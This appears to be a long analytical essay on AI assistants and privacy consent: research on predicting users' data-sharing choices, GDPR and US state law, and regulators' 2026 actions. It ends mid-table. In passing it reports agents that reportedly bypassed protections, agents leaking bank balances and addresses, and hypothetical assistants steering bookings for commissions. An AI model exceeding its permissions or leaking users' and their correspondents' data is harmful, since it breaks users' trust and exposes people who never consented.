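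Google's interest in the outcome is plainer than Apple's. In October it introduced its own agent in Kurian's *Gemini at Work 2026*. From April, large users of the servers will pay between 10 and 50 cents per 1,000 requests, while *AI: Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents* (Parekh, 2026) describes Gemini as already inside. If an assistant made 200 paid requests a day for each user, the fee would be $7.30 to $36.50 per person a year, a real burden for a free product. The fee gives the assistant's maker a reason to check mail less often, but also a reason to store what the assistant has read, which makes the retention limit important.

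Google expects fewer than 1% of active developers to outgrow its standard usage tier, and says the tiers guard against abuse and unintended large-scale data transfers. Those are legitimate aims. The ban on training and the duty to delete would make sense even if Google sold no assistant, and users gain from them whatever its motives. The ban on using the data to build a competing Workspace product is harder to explain on privacy grounds, and so is making sending depend on an undisclosed partner list. Google could answer much of the suspicion by publishing its criteria for partners and holding Gemini to the same limits on memory and deletion.

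## Could software make privacy choices for the user?

However well a company chooses its default settings, an agent that books tables and pays bills will keep receiving requests for data that those settings don't cover, such as a restaurant asking for a phone number or a hotel asking for a passport scan. Several research groups have proposed a separate program to answer such requests. It would learn the user's preferences from past choices or from a description the user gives once, then decide routine requests and refer doubtful ones to the user. Commercial agents already review some actions automatically, but mainly for risk, whereas this program would try to work out what a particular person wants.

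This would keep prompts rare, but most of a user's permissions would depend on a program's guesses about the user. It therefore matters how accurate those guesses are and what exactly the program is guessing.

### Predicting what someone will allow

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* is the fullest test of the idea for AI agents. Yuhao Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States and used the answers of 203. On a website built for the study, each person trained an imaginary assistant by answering 20 permission questions from eight areas of life, such as travel, health and finance. For example, a person might decide whether the assistant could give a tax program their Social Security number to retrieve last year's filing. For each piece of data, people could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only this time. In five of the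 20 questions, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need. Every question came with a warning that this might happen.

People chose "always share" most often for entertainment (56%) and least often for finance (22%). On travel questions, 44% of answers gave the assistant standing access to calendar data, but only 18% did so for a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans. Older people gave standing permission less often, and people who knew AI well gave it more often.

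Many participants noticed when the assistant asked for too much. On the 15 ordinary questions, 68% of participants used "never share" at least once, compared with 79% on the five questions with unnecessary data, even though they had fewer chances to use it there. But participants shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was needed, and about 38% of the time even when they had correctly marked it as unnecessary. A program that copied these choices would also copy the mistakes.

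Wu and colleagues built their predictor from two parts. The first is a language model that receives the user's earlier decisions and a description of the user, including their age group, experience with AI and concern about privacy. It predicts the user's next decision and gives a confidence level. The second part works like a film recommendation service, using the choices of people whose past decisions resemble the user's. When its confidence is high, the language model also receives its suggestion as evidence.

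The researchers tested the predictor on 7,563 "always" and "never" answers from 181 participants. Since 5,244 of these were "always", a program that approved everything would have been right 69% of the time, which makes a useful comparison:

| Program | Requests it decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 69% |
| Predictor, no earlier decisions | 100% | 66.9% |
| Predictor, decisions from 1–4 earlier questions | 100% | 77.7% |
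| Predictor, full history | 100% | 85.1% |
| Predictor, full history, only when very confident | 25.9% | 94.4% |

With no history, the predictor was right slightly less often than a policy of approving every request, although it blocked most of the sharing that people had refused. It became useful after learning from a few decisions. With the full history, it still approved 15.2% of the requests that people had answered with "never share". In 1,000 decisions like those in the study, it would wrongly approve about 47 requests and wrongly refuse about 103.

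The 94.4% figure is more reassuring, but the user has to answer 74% of requests. An assistant that would have asked 18 questions a day would still ask about 13. A designer can choose a threshold between these two settings, but having the assistant ask fewer questions makes its decisions less accurate.

The test also left out the answers that were hardest to automate, in which people told the assistant to check again next time. For data that the tasks needed, these made up more than half of the answers, while "always" made up about 34% and "never" about 11%. Leaving them out makes sense for training a predictor, which needs settled answers to learn from. But someone who says "yes, but ask me next time" has expressed a preference about being asked, and a program that stops asking goes against that preference.

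The predictor's accuracy varied by user and by type of data. It got every decision right for 12.7% of users, but only 49% of decisions right for one user who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. It was always right about hobbies but only 59% of the time about payment details, where most of its errors were refusals to share data that the user would have shared. No real data was at stake, so people may have shared more, or less, than they would with their own data.

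### Starting from a questionnaire

A new user has no history, so the program must begin with what the user says about themselves. *PrivacySIM*, by James Flemings and Murali Annavaram, tested how well nine language models could use such information to predict a person's answers to questions about sharing data. It covered 1,000 people from five published studies, including Wu's. The models received facts about each person's experience with AI, their privacy attitudes and, where available, their age and education, but not their past choices.

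The best model matched 40.4% of people's answers when given their experience and attitudes, compared with 36.3% when given no information about them. Choosing the most common answer to each question would have matched 48.8%, but that method relied on everyone's answers, including those of the person being predicted. Larger models did hardly any better. Instructing two of the models to reason through the privacy calculus made no real difference either, which is stronger evidence against the instruction than against the theory. People who used AI heavily were the hardest to predict, and they are also likely to be among the first to use agents.

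These scores are much lower than Wu's 85%, but the tests were different. Most questions in *PrivacySIM* had four or five possible answers and the model had to pick the exact one, whereas Wu's predictor chose between two. Still, a short description of someone's attitudes seems to be little help in predicting their particular choices.

That is a problem for designs such as the one Freiberger (2026) proposes in *The Privacy Guardian Agent* for handling websites' consent requests. The user would first answer a few questions about how much they know and care about privacy. The agent would then read each site's privacy policy and answer routine requests according to the user's profile. For example, it might accept a news site's analytics cookies for an "unconcerned" user, but would refuse tracking by outside companies for a "fundamentalist". It would refer unclear or risky cases to the user with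 an explanation, and suggest a different site if even the minimum consent looked dangerous. Users could review its reasons and overrule it. Freiberger has not reported any tests of the design.

The agent could refine the profile over time, which Wu's results suggest would help a good deal. But a record of someone's privacy decisions is itself revealing, so Freiberger wants it to stay on the user's device and to contain general patterns instead of a detailed history. The recommendation part of Wu's predictor, however, needs many users' decisions in one place. Leaving that part out would have lowered accuracy only from 85.1% to 84.4% across all requests, though the loss was larger among the confident predictions. Many users may accept less accuracy in exchange for keeping their decisions private.

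### When words and clicks disagree

Suppose someone has told an assistant "never share my location" but has approved nine of the last ten requests for it. A program trained on the person's behaviour would approve the next request, while one that follows their stated preferences would refuse it.

Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, had a language model write a short profile of each survey respondent and used the profile to predict answers the model had not seen. In a British survey about smart home assistants, profiles based on what the researchers called behaviour predicted 87% of answers, and profiles based on attitudes predicted 67%.

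This result favours behaviour less than it seems to, because the "behaviour" in that survey consisted of people's opinions on whether particular transfers of data were acceptable, such as sending their sleeping hours to a fitness app. The result is therefore mostly what the principle of compatibility predicts. "Never share my location" may be a poor guide to the user's next click because it is so general, and a more detailed statement might predict it much better.

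Attitudes also seem to last longer than behaviour. Fawaz and colleagues used profiles from a 2014 survey to estimate how Americans as a whole would answer questions about behaviour in 2023. The profiles based on attitudes worked well, but those based on behaviour did not. The researchers suggest starting from attitudes and updating the profile with recent decisions. That is sensible when attitudes and decisions agree, but it doesn't resolve what to do about the location request.

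Under the privacy calculus, the program should approve, because the user had a particular app and benefit in mind when they gave the nine approvals, but not when they made the statement. They also had ten chances to refuse, which suggests that they did not really want to.

If the user is resigned, however, the nine approvals may mean only that they saw no point in refusing. The program would then automate a choice they never endorsed and remove the prompts at which they sometimes refused. It could also count its own approvals as evidence of the user's preferences. If it approved the next 90 requests and added them to the record, the user would appear to have approved 99 out of 100, although they had decided only ten.

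We can't determine which account is right by measuring the program's accuracy. If the user would keep approving nine requests in ten, a program that always approves will match them 90% of the time, whether they are content or have given up. Resignation can also make people easier to predict. Fawaz and colleagues found resignation as a theme in their profiles, and the predictable people in that group were those who either consistently allowed or consistently refused everything.

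In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked people again about their phone permission decisions to learn whether they stood by them. The 307 participants wrote short privacy statements and made 14,682 usable decisions about whether apps could access things like their contacts or camera. A language model matched 70.4% of these decisions when given the statements and 66.5% without them. The statement raised agreement by more than 50 percentage points for some people but lowered it by as much as 33 for others. Some of those with the largest drops had written permissive statements but refused many requests, and others had written restrictive statements but allowed many.

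The researchers then showed people some of the model's decisions with its reasons. People sided with the model in 49% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it about allowing access. The figure was 60% when the person had allowed access and the model had refused, and 27% when the person had refused and the model had allowed it.

Some of them may have changed their minds because they found the model's explanation persuasive, as Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge. Persuasion alone wouldn't explain why people changed their minds so much more readily in one direction, though some may have felt that the cautious answer was the respectable one. The 60% applies only to approvals that the model had questioned, so it doesn't mean people regret most of what they allow. The result does show that an approval can be a poor record of what someone would choose after a moment's thought, and a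 program that learns from approvals alone would miss this.

A more cautious design still depends on past approvals. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that decides only when an earlier decision logically implies the answer, and otherwise asks the user. If a user let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account, the program infers that the bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. The user can trace each decision to the earlier one that implied it. Compared with a language model reading the same history, the program reduced errors in judging what users would approve by up to 40.6%, on a measure that counts both wrong approvals and missed ones.

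Being able to trace a decision is an advantage, because a user who sees that one regretted approval has led to five others can correct it. Until the user looks, however, the program keeps using that approval as a basis for new decisions. It can apply a preference to new cases by logic, but it can't establish that way whether the first approval expressed a preference.

### Asking which rule to apply

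A program should check whether a narrower rule fits both the statement and the clicks before choosing between them. Perhaps eight of the nine approvals were for maps and taxis during a journey, while the ninth approval and the one refusal were for two different shops. The user may have meant "never share my location with companies that don't need it" but put it more briefly.

The program can then point out the inconsistency to the user and follow up with specific questions, as Fawaz and colleagues recommend. In this case, it might show the user their statement and the ten decisions, then offer three rules: share location with map and taxi services during a journey, ask every time, or never share it. One question like this could replace dozens of prompts. It would also let the user say how the program should treat such requests in general, which the prompts never did.

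The wording of the question matters, because "You usually allow this. Keep allowing it?" makes past clicks the default. A fairer question would list the rules in random order with none preselected, and state truthfully what the user would lose under each. If a taxi app works well with a typed address, the user should know that before answering. A resigned user may also need to see that refusal works, so the program could offer to withhold their location for a week and then report which services had stopped working.

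Asking the user doesn't entirely solve the problem. Someone may choose the broad rule because they think phone companies know where everyone is, and people with present bias may choose one rule on a quiet evening and want another when they are late for a train. Asking also takes time, so it makes sense only for conflicts that matter, and not for those over data such as someone's taste in films.

Until the user answers, the program could let their behaviour make a stated rule stricter but not looser. If someone has said "share my location with shops" but keeps refusing requests, the program would start refusing or asking. If they have said "never" but keep approving requests, it would keep asking until they change the rule. This will annoy people who meant every approval, but they can stop it with one answer, whereas nobody can take back a location once a company has it.

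### Who would make the software?

All of this assumes that the program serves the user. In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), Pasquale and Carter (2025) imagine programs that read the terms a website proposes and reject the ones a user would object to. They warn that companies that want data could make and promote consent software of their own. If the programs worked, these companies would lose data, so they would have good reason to offer lenient versions. These versions might play down the risks of a bad contract, or collect data themselves on the pretext of explaining the contract. Companies could promote them together, as they already lobby together. App stores could rank them above stricter rivals, and the owners of the main stores have an interest in data too.

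Lenient software could be very hard to recognise. Its maker could lower the confidence the software needs before approving a request, without telling users anything false. Users would see fewer prompts and might well prefer that. They would be unlikely to notice the extra approvals, just as many people in the group-chat experiment missed their agent's leaks.

Pasquale and Carter suggest several remedies. Governments could license consent software and require proof that it is free of bias. The law could require makers to disclose conflicts of interest before anyone uses their product, as the European Law Institute, a body that proposes legal reforms, has recommended. It could also treat the software as a fiduciary, obliging it to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client. Non-profit groups such as Consumer Reports could provide the software, and governments could build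 or subsidise it.

Disclosure is the weakest of these options because it relies on people reading another notice, as Pasquale and Carter themselves point out. A fiduciary duty goes further, but someone has to be able to tell when a program has broken it. Licensing could help if regulators tested every product on the same thousand requests and user profiles, then published how often each approved something that the users, asked separately, said they would refuse. Public software would have no advertising business to protect, but some people wouldn't want a government agency to hold a list of what they prefer to keep private.

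They also propose a minimum price. Even honest software may accept many small discounts that each look reasonable to the user, while the company combines the data of millions of people and earns far more from it. As a starting point for debate, they suggest that companies pay people at least 66% of what their data is worth. If a customer's data were worth $30 a year, a bank would owe about $20 for it, not a single $3 discount. This would share the profits more fairly, but one person's data is hard to value in a database of millions. Higher payments also give people more reason to share, and do nothing for the friends and relatives whose details come with the data.

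### Is delegated consent still consent?

People often delegate decisions without giving up their right to make them. Someone who tells a travel agent to book any direct flight under $300 has consented to the flight they get, even if they never saw it listed. Pasquale and Carter compare consent software to a form on which patients record their wishes for end-of-life care in advance, so that someone else can apply them.

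Software can act on the user's consent if the user chose the rule it applies. "Share my location with taxi services during a journey" defines what data may go to whom and when, so it can meet the condition that consent be *specific*. The user can also understand and withdraw it. A program that applies the rule correctly is carrying out the user's consent, even if the user never sees the individual requests. "Do what you think I'd want" is a much weaker basis for consent, because the user can't know what they have agreed to.

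A program that approves a request because the user would probably approve it is predicting the user's choice, and the prediction can be correct without the user having consented. Similarly, if a patient can be asked for consent, a surgeon may not operate merely because 94% of similar patients agree to the operation.

Defenders of prediction can fairly reply that a tired person's hundredth click is weak consent too. If the program is right more often than the exhausted user, it may protect them better, and most people would reasonably care more about that than about who made the choice. But this argument justifies the program by its results, so the company that receives the data shouldn't be able to answer a complaint by saying that the user agreed.

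Freiberger asks how far such automation is compatible with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which requires consent to be "freely given" and "specific". He answers by treating the agent as an aid to the user's decision rather than as their legal representative. That description fits the cases the agent refers to the user, but it fits routine cases less well because the agent decides them alone and the website can't tell whether a person was involved.

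American contract law is more permissive. Pasquale and Carter explain that software can already bind the person it acts for, even if nobody reviewed the terms. If the software makes a mistake, the agreement may stand, and the user may have to seek compensation from the developer under unsettled law. A user could therefore lose privacy through a contract they didn't see or want.

Refusing requests for data raises far fewer difficulties than approving them. A company needs permission only to collect data, and some privacy laws already recognise a refusal that a browser sends automatically. A program could therefore refuse requests based on a prediction of the user's choice, provided that the user can easily find and reverse the refusals. It could approve requests only under a rule that the user has chosen. Its mistakes would then mostly inconvenience the user. Some could still be serious, such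 as withholding an allergy from a hospital, so urgent requests would have to go to the user or follow a rule made for emergencies.

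## What should the law require beyond consent?

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a company that handles personal data needs a legal basis, and consent is one of six. Whichever basis it chooses, the company has other duties that the user cannot waive. American law depends more on what companies disclose, and it varies from state to state. Legislators wrote most of these rules before software could read an inbox and act on it.

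### Consent and its alternatives

Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", which the person must express through a statement or a clear action. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an online lottery run by Planet49, that leaving a pre-ticked box alone is not such an action. Article 7 requires a company that relies on consent to be able to prove that it obtained it, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

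A company can often avoid asking for consent by relying on a contract. Article 6 of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the user. Someone who signs up for an assistant that manages travel has asked it to read their bookings, so the company may need no separate consent for that. But the courts interpret "necessary" strictly. Meta once relied on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that processing justified this way must be objectively indispensable to the service, not merely useful. An assistant's maker would struggle to show that booking someone a flight requires training a model on their mail.

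Article 6 also allows processing for a company's or another person's "legitimate interests", unless the interests of the person whose data it is outweigh them. That person has a right to object, but the company does not have to ask for consent first.

Two duties apply on top of any of these bases. Under Article 5, a company may collect only the data it needs for specified purposes. Article 25 adds protection by default, which means the default settings must limit processing to what each purpose requires, including how much data the company collects and how long it keeps that data. A user's agreement does not release the company from either duty. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines that consent cannot justify collecting data that isn't needed for the stated purpose.

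These duties become less strict as the purpose gets broader. If the purpose is "help the user with anything", nearly every message might count as necessary for it. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that open-ended agents pose a fundamental challenge to laws that depend on consent and fixed purposes. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents by the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly in order to cover everything an agent might do. It also says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

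The UK kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU. A 2025 act of Parliament changed some of it, including the rules on automated decisions, but few of the changes matter for an assistant that reads mail.

### One inbox under the GDPR

Suppose someone in Dublin connects a personal inbox to an assistant. The GDPR does not apply to a "purely personal or household activity", so this user probably has no duties under it to the friends whose emails the assistant reads. But in 2014 the Court of Justice refused this exemption to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. A user who connects the mailbox of a small business would not qualify either.

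The exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for household activities. Their duties depend on whether they are a *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, or a *processor*, which only follows someone else's instructions. A company that fetches one booking on request looks like a processor. If it also decides to keep the mail to improve its product, it is a controller for that use. If the user is exempt and the company successfully claims to be a processor, perhaps nobody owes the user's correspondents most of the GDPR's duties.

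The ICO's summary of the January report lists this uncertainty among the new risks from agents. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. It also thinks members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to maintain an agent's controls without help, which is a reason not to leave that job to the person who gave consent.

The likely legal bases differ for the user and for the people who write to them:

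| What the assistant does | Basis for the user's data | Basis for a correspondent's data |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a booking on request | Contract | Legitimate interests |
| Keeps a searchable copy of the whole inbox | Contract or consent, if the service needs it | Legitimate interests, with a weaker case |
| Reads a letter about an illness | Explicit consent | None clearly fits |
| Trains the company's models on private mail | Not lawful, according to Ireland's regulator | Not lawful, according to Ireland's regulator |

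Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, and a company cannot use this data on the basis of legitimate interests alone. If a friend writes to a user that she has cancer, she has not given the assistant's maker explicit consent, and the other exceptions in Article 9 do not obviously help. Taken literally, Article 9 would also cause problems for ordinary webmail, which stores such messages every day without regulators treating it as unlawful. But an assistant also interprets the message and may act on it, so its maker will find this use harder to justify.

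Even the user's own explicit consent may not be valid. The ICO says valid consent may be difficult to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, for example because the service also works without the sensitive data. Many inbox assistants don't offer such a choice.

Correspondents do have rights. Under Article 14, a company that gets someone's data from another person must normally tell them within a month who it is, what it is doing with the data and where the data came from. Writing to all 300 correspondents of every user would be impractical, and the article exempts companies when notifying people would take "disproportionate effort", provided they protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. A correspondent can also ask for a copy of her data, object to its use or, in some cases, have it deleted. But she would need to know which company to ask, and to answer her,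 the company might have to search the inboxes of everyone she writes to. The ICO calls using people's data without telling them "invisible processing" and warns that it can stop them from using their rights.

### What regulators have told the makers

The first warnings in 2026 concerned security as much as consent, and they relied little on users to protect themselves. On February 12, the Dutch data protection authority advised against using OpenClaw, an open-source agent to which users give full access to their computer, including email and files. It cited major risks of data breaches and account takeovers, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*. The same month, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic artificial intelligence*, a 71-page guide to the weaknesses of agents and the measures organisations could take against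 them. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* identifies "proactive accountability" as the guide's common theme.

In October the ICO announced that ten developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. The changes include clearer information and stronger ways for people to use their rights. The ICO had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents that reportedly bypassed protections, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). "The fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," said Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation. The ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on the day of the announcement.

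The most important statement came from the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) on December 4. The DPC is the lead regulator for the whole EU for many American technology companies, because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents took from private messages, but committed not to after talks with the DPC. The DPC called such training a serious intrusion on both users and non-users, and said it does not comply with the GDPR. It also noted that people who write to an agent's user are unlikely to know that the agent exists.

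The DPC did not say that the training would be acceptable if users consented, so in practice it has set a limit that consent does not remove. The victory is limited, because the DPC did not name the companies or publish the commitments, and no court has ruled on its view. The statement also covers only training and leaves open how much an agent may read, remember or infer. For other kinds of model training, the DPC encourages people to learn how to opt out, which will help careful users much more than those who are resigned to data collection.

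### Europe drops the browser signal

The EU is meanwhile rewriting the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. A new Article 88b would have required websites to accept a choice about tracking that a person's browser or other software sent automatically, once technical standards were ready (PPC Land, *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*). A refusal would have held for at least six months.

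The signal would help under either explanation. Someone who weighs each trade could state a preference once, and someone who has given up could make a refusal that worked everywhere. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) called the signal one of the few proposals in the package that would simplify anything for consumers. The signal would also have given the software described in the previous section an official way to refuse, instead of having to click through banners designed for people.

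On October 21 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a position that left out the signal. Germany and France had warned of harm to the European economy, as Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Google had also lobbied against the provision, according to the privacy group noyb. The Council would let websites skip asking for consent for more purposes, such as measuring their audience, and make them wait four months before asking again. That should remove some banners. But without a browser setting that could answer every request, someone who uses 100 websites that still ask could face 300 requests a year.

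The Council also wants companies to be allowed to train AI on personal data under legitimate interests, with a right for individuals to object. This need not undo the DPC's position, because a regulator could still find that the privacy of personal letters outweighs a company's interest in them. But for less sensitive data, it would put the burden on individuals to object. White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council did keep the GDPR's broad definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

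None of this is law yet. Members of Parliament have tabled over 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and cookie rules, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and could still bring the signal back before the three institutions negotiate a final text.

### American rules

Congress has passed no general privacy law, but many states have. Most of their laws include some form of data minimisation, but the limits differ. In Virginia, a company may collect what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has *disclosed*, so a longer privacy policy can justify more collection. Maryland's law, which has applied to companies' data handling since April 2026, limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for a specific product or service the consumer has *requested*. A company may collect sensitive data, such as health records, only if it is strictly necessary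 to provide that product or service, and may not sell the data at all. Under the Maryland rule, a company whose assistant was asked to book flights could hardly justify keeping the user's letters from a clinic, whatever its policy disclosed.

Maryland's wording refers to what the person "to whom the data pertains" has requested. A friend who emails the user has requested nothing, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid most email assistants. The legislators probably did not intend this.

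About a dozen states, including California and Colorado, require companies to obey an automatic opt-out signal from a browser. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer a setting that sends one. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California accused it of ignoring the signal, among other failings. Compliance still seems poor. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* reports that 87% of US sites ignored the signal after Google changed its analytics service in June, up from 81% before. The article does not explain how these figures were measured, and some of those sites may have had no legal duty to comply.

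The signal mainly opts a person out of having a website sell their data or share it for targeted advertising. It does not restrict what an assistant reads in an account the user has connected. An agent that browses from its own cloud computer will send the signal only if its maker has built that in, so a person who delegates their shopping to one could lose this protection. California's new rules on automated decisions require notice, an opt-out and an explanation when a business uses AI for significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire, but not when someone's own assistant sorts their mail.

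The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies to explain, among other things, how they use and share personal information from conversations. A separate investigation began in summer 2026. CBS News reported in October (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) that the agency was examining possible breaches of consumer protection law. Its demands reportedly covered privacy policies as well as safety incidents. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The FTC has accused neither Anthropic nor OpenAI of breaking the law.

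To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A company can argue that users can avoid the injury by declining to connect an account. That argument fails for people who correspond with users, because they don't get to make that choice, but the FTC would still have to show that they suffered a substantial injury.

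### Helping people choose

If people share data because they judge the trade worthwhile, the law should help them judge it better and give them better offers to choose from. It could start by requiring every assistant to display a short label in a standard format. The label could show how much mail the assistant reads for a typical task, how long the company keeps copies after the user disconnects, whether anyone trains models on the data, and how many other companies receive it. Users could then compare an assistant that keeps copies for 30 days with one that keeps them for a year, much as energy labels let them compare the running costs of fridges.

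Privacy labels work only if they are true. Apple has required them in its App Store since 2020, but developers fill in their own, and a *Washington Post* columnist who checked some in 2021 found many that were false. An auditor could test an assistant with dummy inboxes and publish the results. Even then, a label, like a user review, can only describe average behaviour.

The privacy calculus also supports data portability, since a user who dislikes a company's new terms can leave only if switching is practical. Article 20 of the GDPR already lets people move data they have provided from one service to another. For an assistant, the valuable data is what it has learned about the user over a year of use. A company may argue that it inferred those preferences and that the user did not provide them, so the law would need to make clearer that users can move them. But the assistant's memory may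 also contain details of a friend's divorce or a sister's address, and moving it gives those facts to another company. The law could exclude facts about other people from an automatic transfer, though the new assistant would then work less well.

Labels and competition would do little for people who have given up on protecting their privacy, and because these people ignore labels, the market works less well for everyone else. If most customers do not reward prompt deletion of mail, a company that spends money on it will lose to one that does not.

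### Limits that no click can waive

The resignation account therefore supports rules that work whether or not the user pays attention. For an inbox, a law might let the assistant read only what a task needs, bar the company from using the mail for advertising or training, and require the company to delete its copies when the user disconnects. The deletion rule can cover models as well as files. In 2021, after accusing the photo app company Everalbum of misleading users, the FTC made it delete face recognition models built with their pictures.

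Such lists leave gaps because agents keep taking on new tasks. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two American law professors, proposed a more general rule in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). It would bar companies that people trust with their data from designing products or using the data in ways that conflict with those people's best interests, even if they had accepted the terms. A company would break this rule if its assistant booked a worse hotel because the hotel paid a commission, or waited to ask for access to the user's bank account until the user was stressed.

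Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized a related proposal in 2019. They argued that directors of American companies already have a duty to act in their shareholders' interests, and that a company that depends on targeted advertising cannot be loyal to both them and its users. Their criticism is strongest for social networks. A company that charges users for an assistant can make money by making it useful to them, so its duties to users and shareholders would conflict less. A free assistant from an advertising company has much the same problem as a social network. Defenders can also respond that a statute could put users first.

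Loyalty to the user does not protect other people, and could even hurt them. A loyal assistant might search a friend's old letters for something the user could use in an argument. The law would still need to limit what the assistant collects and keeps in order to protect the user's correspondents.

### Murky consent

Daniel Solove takes a position between these two approaches in *Murky Consent* (2024). He thinks people's agreement to data use nearly always falls somewhere between real consent and none, and that the law is wrong to sort it into valid and invalid. Better prompts will do little to change this. Solove would instead have such consent give the company only a weak, restricted licence, which a regulator or court could withdraw. The company would also have to ask fairly, act loyally, avoid unreasonable risks and not thwart people's reasonable expectations.

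The two incidents described earlier show what this would change. Shane Mac had connected both his bank account and Slack, so a company could argue that he had consented to each. Under Solove's approach, he would not have to prove that either consent was invalid, because no customer could reasonably expect his bank balances to be posted to his colleagues. Matt Robb's case is less clear. He had chosen "always allow" and put his address in a template for buyers, so a court might find that he should have expected a buyer to receive it, though perhaps not without his knowledge.

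Companies can fairly complain that they would never know whether a permission was good enough. Solove intends some of this uncertainty, since it gives companies a reason to be careful. But it is harder on a start-up than on Google, which can afford legal advice and the occasional mistake. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing examples of what users of email or banking assistants may reasonably expect, and treating companies that follow them as compliant.

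### Who pays for protection?

Opponents of firm limits object that such limits treat adults like children. Someone who understands the risks may want an assistant to remember everything, and a law that forbids it replaces their judgement with a legislator's. Solove himself took this objection seriously in 2013, when he described a dilemma in which consent often fails to protect people, but rules that ignore consent take away choices they may want.

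One reply to the objection that such rules are paternalistic is that many of the proposed limits take nothing from the user. If a company may not train on someone's letters, the assistant can still read them and book the flight. It is hard to call that rule paternalistic, because it restricts only what the company does for its own ends. Another reply is that users were never entitled to consent for their friends. Neither reply covers a 30-day limit on indexes, like the one Google may impose, which does take something away from people who want to search older mail. The objection is persuasive against rules like that, and a law could address it by letting users choose a longer period for their own purposes.

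Limits can also favour large firms. If an audit costs $400,000 a year, a company with 20 million users pays two cents per user, while one with 10,000 users pays $40. Exempting small companies outright would be risky, because a start-up's assistant may read as much of each user's mail as Google's. A regulator would do better to offer free test inboxes and standard deletion software, which would reduce the cost of compliance while keeping the same rules for everyone.

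Critics of the GDPR think its regulators have made these costs worse. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), regulators have interpreted the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would read any new exemptions just as narrowly. Berjon answers this kind of criticism in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, arguing that people and businesses invest and trade more readily when they can depend on the rules. This seems plausible for assistants. Without legal protection, a person may connect their bank account only to a company they have heard of. A guaranteed right to deletion would make it less risky to try an unknown one.

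### What the GDPR's record shows

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to measure some of its effects. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Losing some of the existing apps may not matter much, particularly if they could not survive without harvesting data. The loss of new apps is more serious, because nobody can know which of them would have been good.

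Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors a week after the law took effect, and that the market for these suppliers became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, which suggests that websites were cautious at first and relaxed when few penalties followed. The findings support both the critics' worry about concentration and the complaint that regulators did too little.

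The law did reduce how much data companies hold. Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones and found that the European firms stored 26% less data two years after the law took effect. Privacy advocates would count this as a success, but Demirer and colleagues also found that the law raised the firms' costs.

Consent requirements have worked poorly in practice. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met what they considered the law's minimum requirements. In a related experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. These results illustrate critics' complaint that consent rules permit whatever people click through.

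Defenders of consent can answer that the law already banned most of those designs and that regulators had failed to enforce it. Google added a "reject all" button for its European users soon after France's data protection authority fined it €150 million at the start of 2022 for making refusal harder than acceptance. Enforcement can therefore improve the choices people are given. But this enforcement took more than three years, and it concerned a single button that anyone could inspect. An assistant can word its requests for access differently every day, which makes them much harder for a regulator to check.

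These studies cannot show whether consent rules or firm limits work better, because the GDPR introduced both at once. A company may have left the market because of the cost of asking for consent, the duty to minimise data or the legal bills.

### Measures that both explanations support

The two explanations lead to the same recommendation more often than their supporters suggest:

| Measure | If people judge the trade worthwhile | If people have given up on control |
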